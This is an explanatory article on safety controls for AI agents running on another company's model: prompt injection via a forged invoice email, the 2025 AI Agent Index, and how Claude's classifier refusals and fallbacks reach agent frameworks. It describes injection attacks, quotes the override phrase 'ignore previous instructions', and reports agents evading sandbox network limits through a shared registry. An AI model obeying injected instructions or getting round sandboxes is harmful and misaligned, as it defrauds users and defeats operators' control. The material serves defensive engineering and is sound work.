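# Safeguards and control in AI agents that run on another company's model

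## How an agent runs on another company's model

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in steps, acting on other software. It might search the web, edit files, send messages or move money. The model only produces text. The agent framework (also called a harness or scaffold) is the software that builds the model's prompts, runs the tools the model calls and keeps its memory. In most agents, one company or open-source project writes the framework, and a separate model provider, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, hosts the model and sells access to it.

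This division of labour also divides the safety controls. A model provider can train its model to decline certain requests, filter the traffic and close a customer's account. The framework determines which actions the model's output may trigger. For example, a bookkeeper might tell an agent to read the firm's mailbox and pay the invoice from its paper supplier.

### The loop

The framework reaches the model through an API, the interface that carries requests to the hosted model and brings back its output. Each request contains the standing instructions that the agent's developers wrote (the system prompt), the history of the task so far, and a description of every tool on offer, with its name, its purpose and the fields it needs. Here the tools are read_mail, send_mail and pay_invoice. The model returns either ordinary text or a tool call, a structured request that the framework do something.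 The errand takes three requests:

1. The framework sends the instructions, the bookkeeper's order and the tool descriptions. The model returns a call to read_mail.
2. The framework fetches the unread messages from the mail service and sends everything again, with the text of the emails added. The model returns a call to pay_invoice, with a payee, an account number and the sum of £1,840.
3. The framework instructs the bank, gets a confirmation and sends everything a third time with the confirmation added. The model returns a sentence telling the bookkeeper about the payment. That reply contains no tool call, so the loop ends.

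Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own," and OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same loop. The exceptions are a few tools, such as web search and code execution, that Anthropic can run on its own servers, in which case the framework only reads the outcome. Most tool traffic goes to tools that the customer defines and runs, which would normally include those for a firm's mailbox and bank account.

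The model keeps nothing between requests, so the framework sends the history each time and controls what text the model receives. A model can take in only so much text at once, and when a long task exceeds that limit, the framework has to cut something. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) warns that cutting from the beginning may remove the safety instructions, and that an attacker can cause this deliberately by padding the conversation. A rule such as "never pay a new account without asking" therefore depends on the framework's code to keep it in the prompt.

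### The parties

Suppose a company that sells accounting software offers the bookkeeping agent. That company is the operator, which runs the agent and holds the account with the model provider. The bookkeeper is the end user, who usually has no account with the provider and may not know which model the agent uses. If the bookkeeper's firm had installed an open-source framework and paid for the API itself, it would be both operator and end user. *LAAF*, a review of the accountability literature by Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), instead separates integrators, who build the prompts and tools, from deployers, who set policy and put the system into a workflow. An operator can be either or both.

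The mail service and the bank are outside services that interact with the framework under the firm's credentials and don't need to interact with the model provider. The people who write to the mailbox have no agreement with anyone in the chain, but what they write ends up in the prompt.

Other companies may stand between the operator and the provider, such as a cloud reseller that runs the provider's model on its own infrastructure. Amazon Web Services (AWS) does this in its Bedrock service, keeping each model in accounts that the model's maker cannot enter. The maker therefore has no access to customers' prompts or logs, according to AWS's *Data protection*. An exception came in June 2026, when InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers could use Claude Fable 5 only if they let their prompts and outputs go to Anthropic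 for 30 days, with human review. Within months, AWS took over the monitoring for the same model. AWS's *Data retention* now states that AWS keeps the traffic for up to 30 days, may review it, and does not share it with the model provider.

A gateway passes requests on to several providers. OpenRouter's *Principles* advertises a single standard API for dozens of providers, which lets developers switch between them without changing code. OpenRouter compares the available providers' actual costs and response speeds for each request, so two successive requests in the invoice errand could go to different companies. By default, OpenRouter stores data about each request, such as its length, but not the prompt itself. It makes exceptions for suspected child sexual abuse material and for certain routes on which it or the provider may keep text to prevent abuse. The providers have their own retention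 policies, and OpenRouter leaves it to customers to exclude providers whose policies don't suit them.

An operator can also run an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, without a model provider. The only safeguard left from the model's maker is then whatever safety behavior was trained into the weights, and further training can weaken it. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) cites work in which training on about ten harmless examples weakened a model's safety training by more than 30 percent.

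### Where a control can sit

| Control | Who can change it | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour trained into the model | The model provider, or anyone able to train the model further | The text of the current request |
| Safety classifiers: separate models that flag prohibited categories | The model provider | Requests and outputs, as text |
| Account monitoring | The model provider, or a reseller in its place | One account's traffic over time, so far as anyone stores it |
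| The framework's filters | The operator and the framework's developers | All text going to and from the model, and the raw data from tools |
| Tool permissions and human approval | The operator, often the end user too | The exact tool call; a person sees what the framework displays |
| Sandbox: a closed-off environment for the agent's processes | Whoever administers the machine | Files, programs and network connections, without their purpose |
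| Contract | The provider or reseller that writes the terms | Nothing directly; it works through logs, reports and complaints |

The filters, permissions, approval steps and sandbox are framework-side checks, meaning that the framework applies them independently of the model provider. *From Models to Services* (2026) sorted 50 defences for hosted models by who has to deploy them. Customers and application developers can add 20 of them on top of an unchanged API, but only the provider can build in the other 30, which include safety classifiers. The count covers privacy and cryptographic methods as well as agent safety, so the proportion is only a rough guide, but an operator who wants a better classifier inside the provider's service has to wait for the provider.

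### Prompt injection

Suppose one of the unread emails is a forgery that looks like the paper supplier's invoice. The forger has added a line at the bottom, in white text on a white background, telling any AI system that reads it to pay the invoice to the account below and not mention the change. Hiding instructions in material that an agent reads is called prompt injection.

Prompt injection works because a language model doesn't separate instructions from data. It predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, including both the bookkeeper's order and the forger's line. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the attack with SQL injection, in which a stranger types a database command into a web form. Programmers can prevent that older attack because a database can keep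 commands and data strictly apart. The article concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection and should design their systems with the damage it can do in mind.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker, a language model the company trained to find prompt injections that work against its browser agent. One attack it found in testing used an email planted in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter.

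### One turn past every control

The errand's second request contains the forged email. The framework can scan the text for suspicious phrases before sending it. David C is wary of lists of such phrases because an attacker can reword "ignore previous instructions" in endless ways.

The provider's safety classifiers read the request and the reply. If one flags something, the result is a refusal, a term that also covers the model declining in its own words. The framework may then try a fallback, sending the request to a different model. Some providers loosen certain classifiers under trusted access, a programme for people and organisations whose identity and purpose they have checked. None of this is likely to affect the invoice, since paying a paper supplier is not a prohibited activity.

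The model's training has a better chance of stopping the attack. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), developers train current models to rank the system prompt above the user, and the user above anything a tool returns. The hidden line arrived through read_mail, so it should count for least. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, none of the attacks in 129 browser scenarios succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and on a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan the attackers' success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 percent, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. The model is therefore a real barrier, but even a low failure rate matters because a fraudster can send the same invoice to thousands of firms.

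Some of the more alarming figures also deserve suspicion. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) reported an attack success rate of 21.7 percent when it counted every use of the attacker's target tool, but 1.2 percent for the same runs when it also checked the arguments of each call. Checking the arguments matters because, in the invoice example, a normal run and a hijacked run both call pay_invoice and differ only in the account number.

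Account monitoring looks for patterns across many requests, so its reach depends on what the provider stores. Under zero data retention, the provider does not keep an operator's requests and outputs. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledged that its existing checks for such customers judge each interaction separately, although some misuse is visible only across several. The company previewed a system that would connect interactions without giving its staff the content. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic had meanwhile required business customers to accept 30 days' storage to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. With or without storage, monitoring is of little use against the forger, who has no account. The operator may attach a safety identifier, a stable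 anonymised code for the end user behind each request, but that code would identify the bookkeeper.

Suppose the hidden line has worked, and the model's reply comes back over the API as a call to pay_invoice with the forger's account number. No payment has been made yet. *MCP-DPT* (2026) calls the application that hosts the agent the "final programmable control point prior to tool invocation". One good use of that control point follows from OpenAI's advice that developers should not let the model fill in values their own code already has. If pay_invoice accepts only a supplier's name and an invoice number, and ordinary code looks up the bank account in the firm's ledger, the model cannot pass the forger's account number to the tool. Checking the form of the call would not help, because the forger's account number is well formed.

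The framework can also prompt a person for approval. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends explicit approval for financial transactions, though a prompt reading "Pay paper supplier £1,840?" gives the bookkeeper no reason to hesitate unless it also shows that the account is new. David C relays a stricter rule that a model processing a stranger's text should have no more privileges than the stranger. Taken literally, this rule forbids the errand, because the agent has to both read strangers' mail and make payments. Splitting the work gets round this, with the model that reads the mail having no payment tool and passing on only an invoice number and a sum for other code to check.

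The sandbox is the last layer between the agent and the bank. It can stop the agent from copying the ledger to an unknown server, but it has to leave the connection to the bank open, and payments to the wrong account use the same connection as correct ones. Agents can also get around a sandbox. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recounts how agents in internal training and evaluation, with some of the model's safeguards off, used a shared software registry to pass messages between supposedly isolated runs and bypass network restrictions. The paper still argues for limits outside the model, because a defence inside the model makes permission to act depend on how the model interprets a text.

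After the money moves, the third request sends the bank's confirmation to the provider, which receives only a line of text. According to Anthropic's documentation, the model gets the tool's description and the returned result, never the code behind it. The provider could therefore receive exactly the same text if the accounting company were testing its product with a dummy bank. The operator can see the bank's reply and the firm's balance, but it cannot inspect the model's weights or the provider's classifiers, and OpenAI, for one, does not disclose its models' full reasoning traces to outsiders. Chaturvedi and colleagues note that providers alter weights and safety layers after release, so an operator's tests may no longer describe the current system.

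That leaves the contract. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* makes the customer responsible for its own and its end users' inputs and for the content they generate. If AWS suspects a violation, it may email the address on the account, and it may suspend access if nobody answers. These terms protect the service from its customers but don't help recover the £1,840.

In this case the operator could have blocked the payment, and checking the firm's own ledger would have revealed the false account number. The provider could have cut off the model at any moment but had almost no information showing that it should. The bookkeeper may have clicked "approve". Wibowo and Polyzos call safety a shared responsibility of model providers and agent builders, which is sensible engineering advice but does not say who bears the loss. Any agent built this way raises three separate questions: who can stop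 it, who can see that it should be stopped, and who is answerable for what it did.

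## Who controls what in thirty widely used agents

The invoice agent was an invented example. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 real, widely used agents, including who built each one, whose model it runs on and which safeguards its developer describes. The index, published in February 2026, describes the products as they were on 31 December 2025.

### How 95 candidates became 30 agents

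The researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to search for important agents, which produced 95 candidates. They checked these against existing directories and then screened them themselves. To qualify, an agent had to work with little supervision, pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls of its own, have write access to a computer and handle loosely worded tasks. It also had to be usable by members of the public without engineering skills and show one sign of importance, such as 10,000 searches, 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub or a developer worth at least $1 billion.

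Agents also had to be general-purpose, which excluded tools that only write code or analyse legal documents. The coding tool Cursor and the legal agent Harvey were candidates but did not make the final 30. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, qualified because people can use it for other work. OpenClaw, an open-source framework, drew wide attention only after the cut-off. The final list has 12 chat applications with tools, 5 browser agents and 13 enterprise products, most of which let a business build agents for its own workflows.

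Seven of the authors then filled in 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in all. Each author handled particular fields for all 30 agents, so the same person judged, for example, every agent's sandboxing. A second author reviewed every entry.

The researchers worked from public documents, websites and demos, and ran no tests. "None found" means that they found no public description of a safeguard, though the company may well have one. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but received substantive replies about only 4 of the 30 entries. The Index is best read as a record of what a careful buyer could have found out at the end of 2025.

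### Whose models the agents use

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google built ten of the 30 agents listed on the AI Agent Index website. Chinese companies built five, and the other fifteen come from companies such as Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP, Opera and Perplexity. Staufer and colleagues found that only the frontier labs and the Chinese developers run their own proprietary models, and that most agents rely mainly on GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

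Their headline claim that nearly all the agents depend on these three families combines two kinds of dependence. Some agents, such as ChatGPT, run on their own developer's model. Only the dependence of the other fifteen matters for control, and most of those rent their central model from a company that also sells its own agents.

Nine of the 30 agents explicitly let the user choose among model providers. This is mainly a feature of enterprise products, though not all of them offer it. HubSpot's Breeze agents, for example, support only OpenAI's models, and HubSpot's software picks which one to use.

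### Safeguards on paper

Consumer agents tend to come with framework-side checks built in, while companies that sell agent builders more often offer them as optional modules that the customer has to switch on. Eight of the 30 agents limit what their tools may do, and seven have documented defences against prompt injection. The researchers found a documented sandbox for only nine agents, mostly coding tools and browser agents, and no documented guardrails for another nine. Four products, from Alibaba, HubSpot, IBM and n8n, run autonomously with no documented way for the user to stop them.

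There is even less evidence on whether the safeguards work. The developers of 25 agents disclose no internal safety results, and the researchers found no information about third-party testing for 23 agents. Nine agents have published scores on capability benchmarks, so some developers publish capability results without disclosing internal safety results.

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, and 135 of the 240 safety entries for the 30 agents are empty. The share of empty entries is highest for enterprise products (66 percent) and browser agents (60 percent), compared with 44 percent for chat applications. This measure is rough because one of the eight fields lists known incidents, and a blank there may only mean that nobody has reported one.

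Four systems have an agent-specific system card, a document in which the developer reports its safety tests: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. That count is generous, because the Index's entry for Claude Code cites the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which is a model rather than an agent, and elsewhere the Index lists only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use as having a dedicated card.

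### Three agents compared

Staufer and colleagues examined one agent of each type more closely. The three differ most in how many companies share control.

| | ChatGPT Agent | Perplexity Comet | HubSpot Breeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | OpenAI's own | Mainly other companies' | OpenAI's |
| Framework | OpenAI | Perplexity | HubSpot, with templates that the customer fills in |
| Where it acts | A virtual computer that OpenAI hosts | A browser, on other companies' websites | The customer's own business records |
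| Human approval | Needed for sensitive steps such as checkout | None once a task has started | On by default, but agents that start automatically can run without it |
| Published safety tests of the agent | System card | None found | A penetration test, without method or results |

OpenAI controls every layer of ChatGPT Agent except the websites it visits. It can train the model to decline a request, make the framework ask the user to confirm a purchase, and restrict the virtual computer's network access, and it can adjust these safeguards to work together. ChatGPT Agent is also the only one of the 30 agents that cryptographically signs its web requests, so websites can verify where they came from. Its weak point is that users may not notice when they move from asking harmless questions to having the agent act on the web, because both happen in the same chat window.

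Perplexity controls Comet's browser and framework, but Comet acts on websites whose owners may have no agreement with Perplexity. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent on Amazon's site. In 2025 security researchers showed that text on a malicious page could work as a command to Comet. Perplexity has published research on defending against such attacks, but the Index found no safety results for Comet itself, which operates at the highest level of autonomy in the Index.

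Three parties share control of Breeze. OpenAI supplies the model, HubSpot writes the framework, and HubSpot's customer decides what triggers an agent and whether a person must approve its actions. The customer can't inspect the model, and HubSpot can't foresee every way its customers will use Breeze. The best protection may be a side effect of the product's design, which keeps Breeze mostly inside the customer's own databases and so limits the damage it can do elsewhere.

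### Why testing the model does not test the agent

Most published safety evidence concerns the model, and Staufer and colleagues object that an agent's dangerous behaviour also depends on its planning, tools, memory and rules. In the invoice example, two companies could build bookkeeping agents on the same model. One agent might let the model fill in account numbers, while the other looks them up in the firm's ledger. Both products would get the same score on any test of the model alone, but a forged email could make only the first send money to the forger's account.

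Model tests are still useful because they indicate how often an injected instruction will get past the model's training, which a developer needs to know before deciding how much other protection to add. But a buyer who sees only the model's results knows about only one of the agent's several safeguards.

Testing a whole agent is hard because each result holds for only one combination of model, tools and permissions. An enterprise product that lets customers change all three has more combinations than anyone could test. The developer could at least test the default configuration and publish the results, which would be an improvement for most of the 30 agents.

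The researchers argue that "no single entity bears clear responsibility" for what an agent does, because the model provider, the framework's developer and the business that deploys the agent each have only part of the information. The three case studies support the point about information, since none of the parties behind a Breeze agent can see all of it. They are weaker evidence that no one is clearly responsible. Contracts and the EU's AI Act allocate some responsibility, and the Index does not record who paid for a failure or was held responsible for it.

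The Index also doesn't establish that an agent is safer when one company controls every layer. It lists eight agents with known incidents or reported security concerns. Three of them (ChatGPT, Claude Code and Gemini Enterprise) are among the ten built by the big American labs, and the other five are among the fifteen from other companies outside China, so the share is roughly a third in both groups. The integrated companies clearly publish more information, but this comparison can't settle whether their agents are safer, because the numbers are tiny and researchers probably look hardest at famous products.

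### What dependence on a few models means for safety

In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Leon Staufer warns that a price rise, an outage or a safety regression in one model "could cascade across hundreds of AI agents". The safety regression is the most worrying of the three because it may go unnoticed. When an outage stops the invoice agent, the bookkeeper can see that it has stopped and pay the supplier by hand. But if an update makes the model slightly worse at ignoring instructions in emails, every agent built on it becomes easier to hijack while still appearing to work normally.

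Staufer also sees an advantage in this dependence. If most agents run on a few models, evaluators can concentrate on those models, and a provider that fixes a weakness fixes it for all its customers at once. Staufer adds that frameworks that can use several providers' models may reduce lock-in.

These two advantages partly conflict. The more freely agents move between models, the less people can learn about them from testing any one model. Switching models also replaces the trained behaviour, the safety classifiers and the account monitoring, so only the checks in the framework remain. An operator that wants to be able to switch therefore has good reason to put its most important checks there.

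Switching hosts can be awkward even when the model stays the same. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) measured open-weight models that several companies host and found that speed, compatibility, error handling and the amount of text accepted per request varied materially between hosts. If the new host accepts less text, the framework is also more likely to cut a safety instruction from the prompt.

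Many developers don't use the option. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, analysed anonymised records from the gateway OpenRouter. Only 35.8 percent of the applications there used two or more models in April 2026. This figure understates switching, because an application that changed models between months would still count as using one. But it suggests that few applications regularly use a second model, even on a service designed to make that easy.

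### Whether the picture held in 2026

The same records show spending becoming more concentrated among developers while usage became less concentrated. Borri and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of all developers' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and five equal companies score 2,000. Measured by spending, the index rose from 1,996 in January 2024 to 3,436 in April 2026, which is like going from five equal companies to about three. Measured by tokens, the word fragments providers use to count text, it fell from 1,509 to 1,117, the equivalent of about nine equal companies.

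Cheap open-weight models explain much of the difference. In April 2026 they accounted for 48.4 percent of tokens but 15.3 percent of spending. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) reports that their share of tokens had risen to 78 percent in the week of 23 November, up from 31 percent a year earlier, although closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending.

Agents were central to this change. OpenRouter identifies agents by how an account key behaves, and by that classification they sent 79 percent of all tokens in November. Open-weight models handled more than 70 percent of tokens that month, so agents using open-weight models must have accounted for at least about half of the platform's tokens.

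Many of those models are Chinese. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported that Chinese models processed 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November. In early December, OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* listed one DeepSeek model first with 77.8 trillion tokens a week, about six times as many as the runner-up. Heavy reliance on one model has therefore returned in another form. If the weights are public, other companies can host the model when one host fails or raises its prices, but a flaw in the model's training would affect users of every host.

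Borri and colleagues estimate that OpenRouter carries about 2 percent of the world's tokens and probably has more than its share of developers and sophisticated users. It carried 3.13 quadrillion tokens in the year to November 2026, slightly less than the 3.2 quadrillion that Google reported processing in one month that spring. People who choose a gateway are also the most likely to shop around, so OpenRouter's figures probably overstate the move to open-weight models elsewhere.

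Evidence from large companies looks more like the Index. SaaStr's *Who's Winning Enterprise AI Now?* cites an Enterprise Technology Research survey of about 500 respondents. In March 2026, 56 percent of enterprises were using OpenAI's models and planned to continue, compared with 48 percent for Claude and 40 percent for Gemini. These shares total 144 percent, so at least a fifth of the enterprises must use more than one of the three. The survey covers all uses of AI, not only agents. Even on OpenRouter, the lead in spending was still shifting between Google and Anthropic at the end of the year. EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026) dates Google's first lead of the year to 30 November.

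The finding that agents depend on GPT, Claude and Gemini probably still holds for commercial products like those in the Index, but it may no longer hold for agents in general. When an agent runs on an open-weight model, the model's maker may never see the traffic and cannot withdraw copies that others have already downloaded. Any filtering or monitoring outside the framework is then up to the company that hosts the model.

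## How Claude's refusals reach an agent, and what the agent does next

When an agent runs on a closed model, the provider can decline any request in the middle of a task. A person using a chat application sees a notice and decides what to do, while an agent receives a few fields of data, and its framework has to recognise them and choose the next step.

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to upgrade the login library in an old application, run the tests and fix whatever breaks. The agent runs on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The job takes several hundred requests, and many of the files deal with passwords and past security holes.

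### Three forms of refusal

Claude may decline a request in ordinary text. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* classes this as a standard text response, so no field marks it as a refusal and the framework would have to detect it from the wording. A simple agent loop also ends the task when a reply contains no tool call, so the agent could stop with the upgrade half done and deliver the refusal as its final report.

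The API may instead reject the input because it fails a validation or copyright check. The framework then receives an error code in the 400s, the web's range for faulty requests, which most software already handles. These errors don't always concern safety. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists technical causes of the same code, such as a request from an account without the 30-day data retention that Fable 5.2 requires.

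When a safety classifier stops a request, the response has status code 200, which means success, and its stop_reason field is "refusal". Monitoring that counts only errors will miss the refusal. In a batch of requests, any that a classifier stops are also marked "succeeded".

The distinction between ordinary text and a classifier stop may be less clear. In *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (June 2026), Bricken, Murag and Grace wrote that the model's own refusals also arrive with the stop_reason "refusal". A framework should handle refusals in either form.

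### What the classifiers look for

When a classifier stops Claude, a second field, `stop_details`, gives the policy area and a short explanation. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* defines five categories. The table also lists the fallback models given in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*.

| Category | What it covers | Fallback from Fable 5.2 | Charge if stopped before any output |
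|---|---|---|---|
| cyber | Possible cyber harm, such as malware or exploit development | Opus 4.8 | No |
| bio | Possible biological harm, such as dangerous lab methods | Opus 5 | Yes |
| frontier_llm | Help with developing competing AI models | Opus 5 | Yes |
| reasoning_extraction | Requests to reproduce the model's internal reasoning in its answer | None | Yes |
| general_harms | Other areas of the usage policy | Not listed | No |

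The opening list of models in *Refusals and fallback* stops at Fable 5.1. According to the migration guide, Fable 5.2 uses the same categories as Fable 5.1, and its permitted fallbacks are Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

The category can be empty when a refusal fits none of the five, so a framework should check stop_reason first and use the category only to decide what to do next. Anthropic changes the wording of the explanation, so software that searches it for particular phrases will eventually break.

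Agent developers can trigger a reasoning_extraction refusal by accident. Some prompts tell the model to fill in a "reasoning" field before it answers, and the instruction may be in a tool description that the developers have forgotten. Anthropic advises changing the prompt, for example to ask for a short explanation of the result. The frontier_llm category has been more contentious because Anthropic at first limited such requests without telling users, as the programmer Simon Willison reported.

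The classifiers review everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory. In the login upgrade, the library's list of changes might describe how attackers exploited an old version. That text could set off the cyber classifier even though the developer asked only for an upgrade.

### Stops before and during the output

If the classifier acts before the model writes anything, the response is empty and the framework has nothing to discard. A classifier can also act while the model is writing, when the framework may already have received several paragraphs and the beginning of a tool call. Anthropic tells developers to treat that output as incomplete and discard it.

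When a model refuses partway through a response and a fallback model takes over, the fallback model continues from the partial text if the framework is streaming the output (receiving it piece by piece as the model writes it). It doesn't receive the first model's tool calls or reasoning. If the framework waits for whole responses, the API drops the partial output and the fallback model starts the answer over.

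Frameworks that run each tool call as soon as it arrives can end up repeating an action. Suppose Fable 5.2 requests a database change and begins a second call, and then the classifier stops the response. If the framework has already made the change, the fallback model has no record of it and may request it again. A framework can avoid this by waiting for the response to end before running any tool.

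### Fallback, step by step

Anthropic treats most classifier stops as a reason to use a weaker model rather than as a ban on the subject. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Opus 5 lacks Fable 5's level of biological capability and so can't help a malicious user as much. The API can therefore run the very request it has just declined:

1. The framework sends the request to Fable 5.2 with a field called fallbacks set to "default". Claude's own apps switch models automatically, but API customers have to ask for it.
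2. A classifier stops the request and assigns a category.
3. The API looks up the model that Anthropic recommends for that category. If there is none, the refusal stands.
4. The API runs the same request on the recommended model and returns a single response. The response names the model that answered, marks where one model's output gave way to the other's, and lists every attempt.

The operator can instead choose up to three models, which the API tries in the order listed. Each must be a permitted target for the requested model, and none may appear twice. Fable 5.2 has only two permitted targets, so its list can't have more than two entries. The request must also be valid for every model on the list, or the API rejects it at the start.

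The default saves the operator maintenance because Anthropic updates the routing as its recommendations change. However, the model that handles declined requests can then change without any change to the operator's code, which is a drawback for an operator that tests its agent carefully. With a named list, the operator chooses the models itself.

Both methods are in beta and work only on Anthropic's own API and on the version of Google Cloud's service that Anthropic manages. Elsewhere, including on Amazon Bedrock, the framework must retry the request. Anthropic's software library has a component that detects the refusal, resends the request to the next model on the operator's list and records which model accepted it. Developers can use this component or write their own. Claude Haiku 5.5 requires one or the other because it has no fallback on the server.

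After a fallback, the API keeps a record for about an hour and sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model, if they also include the fallbacks field. Anthropic calls this sticky routing. The record consists of the model's name and a hash, a short code computed from the conversation, so Anthropic doesn't need to store the text for this purpose. Without sticky routing, the flagged text in the history would probably trigger the same classifier on every turn. But the API may still try Fable 5.2 again at any time, so a job that lasts several hours could switch back and forth between models.

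#### When the fallback model is busy

Every operator has rate limits, which cap how much it can send to each model in a given period. If the operator has reached its limit for the fallback model, or that model is overloaded, the API returns the original refusal without attempting the fallback. Where possible, it also names a model for the framework to try directly. Only a classifier stop triggers fallback, so it doesn't help when Fable 5.2 itself is busy.

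The fallback limit is most likely to matter when many agents trigger the same classifier at once. For example, after a serious security hole is disclosed, thousands of agents might start installing the same patch and reading the same warning. An operator that set its fallback limit for ordinary traffic would then see refusals just as its customers were trying to secure their systems.

#### Who pays for a refusal

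The June version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* said that a refusal before any output would cost nothing and wouldn't count against rate limits. Anthropic now charges for such refusals in the bio, frontier_llm and reasoning_extraction categories, and all refusals count against rate limits. The change is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the company's safeguards. Under the June rules, someone could send thousands of variations of a forbidden request and pay nothing for those refused before any output. Anthropic chose those three categories because it measured few false positives in them.

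At Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens, a bio refusal with 200,000 tokens of history costs $1.60. It costs 4 cents if the whole history comes from a prompt cache, which stores text the model has already processed. When a classifier stops the output partway through, Anthropic charges for the input and the output already written, in every refusal category.

Switching models would normally add another cost, because the fallback model has to build its own cache. In June, according to Bricken and colleagues, writing to a cache cost 1.25 or 2 times the ordinary input price, depending on how long the cache lasted, while reading from one cost a tenth of the ordinary price. Anthropic's fallback credit covers the difference, so the operator doesn't pay to cache the conversation twice.

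A framework that retries a refused request itself must claim the fallback credit with a code from the refusal. According to AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)*, it has five minutes to do so on Bedrock, and the retry's instructions, messages and tools must exactly match those of the refused request, apart from any partial output added at the end. The framework will lose the credit if it edits the message history before retrying, and may lose it if it waits for a person to approve the switch to the fallback model.

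### What the framework must do

The framework should check stop_reason on every response before it reads the content, which is easy to forget outside the main loop. A retry button, a background job or a subagent (a helper that the main agent starts for part of a task) may also build its own request without the fallbacks field. If one subagent receives a refusal, only that subagent moves to the fallback model, so a single job may run on two models at once.

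When a provider stops a response for safety reasons, the agent may still run a tool call that was cut off. *Tool-Using Agents Must Handle Provider Safety Termination Signals Correctly*, from the open-source agent framework DeerFlow, describes how a cut-off call to write a file could save half a report, and how a cut-off command could run with missing arguments. DeerFlow's developers added a check that removes all tool calls from a response stopped this way. The check keeps the partial text, notifies the user and logs the names of the removed tools, but not their arguments, which may contain the material that caused the stop.

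Sending the same request to the same model again usually produces another refusal, because the flagged text is still in the history. If the framework doesn't switch models, it has to remove or rephrase the turn that caused the refusal, or clear the history. The agent can easily undo this fix. For example, if the framework deletes the library's changelog, the agent may find it missing, fetch it again and trigger the classifier again. Limiting retries per request at least stops the loop. Repeated violations may also lead a provider to restrict the operator's account.

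The framework also needs to record which model produced each response, since it may not be the model the framework requested. The marker between two models' output isn't enough, because under sticky routing the fallback model answers from the start and there is no handoff to mark. Anthropic recommends counting refusals and successful fallbacks separately and raising an alert when the two numbers diverge.

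### Other providers and frameworks

An agent that can use several providers has to recognise several signals. According to DeerFlow, Azure OpenAI sets a field called finish_reason to "content_filter", and the accompanying text may be incomplete. Amazon Bedrock has at least two signals. A Claude model there returns the same "refusal" as on Anthropic's API, while Bedrock's own filtering product, Guardrails, returns "guardrail_intervened". Alibaba Cloud may report a blocked output as an error called DataInspectionFailed. A framework that checks only successful responses would miss this error.

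By default, DeerFlow recognises the usual signals from OpenAI-compatible services, Anthropic and Gemini. It doesn't recognise "guardrail_intervened" or "sensitive", the signal that the Chinese GLM models use when they stop a streamed response. An operator can set a different list of signals, but it replaces the default list, so an operator who lists only GLM's signal switches off detection of Anthropic's.

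The UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks* warns that when a model refuses a test task in Inspect, the institute's framework for testing models, the task typically scores zero, just as if the model had tried and failed. Researchers can make Inspect raise an error instead, or have it use Anthropic's fallback and log which model answered. Inspect's cost estimates leave out attempts that a classifier declined before any output, although Anthropic now charges for some of these. A spending limit based on the estimates can therefore allow more spending than the operator intended.

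Pydantic AI, a Python framework for building agents, lets developers list models from different companies and tries each in turn, as Pydantic's *Overview* explains. If content filtering stops a response, the framework treats this as an exception and by default sends the request to the next model, as it would after a server failure. The response records which model answered. Developers can also write their own tests to decide when to switch based on a response's content, but these work only when the framework waits for the whole response.

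The DeerFlow approach is the safest starting point for an agent that can change things, because it treats a safety stop as an interruption regardless of what else the response contains. Someone still has to decide whether the job should continue on another model.

### Why rare errors matter in long tasks

A classifier that rarely makes mistakes can still interrupt a large share of long jobs. Let *p* be the chance that it wrongly stops one call, and *n* the number of calls in a job. If the calls are independent, the chance of at least one wrong stop is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a hypothetical rate of 0.1 percent and 400 calls, that chance is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 33 percent.

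| False-positive rate per call | 40 calls | 400 calls | 4,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.4% | 3.9% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 3.9% | 33% | 98% |
| 1% | 33% | 98% | Nearly 100% |

To keep the share of interrupted 400-call jobs below 5 percent, the classifier could make no more than about one mistake in 7,800 calls.

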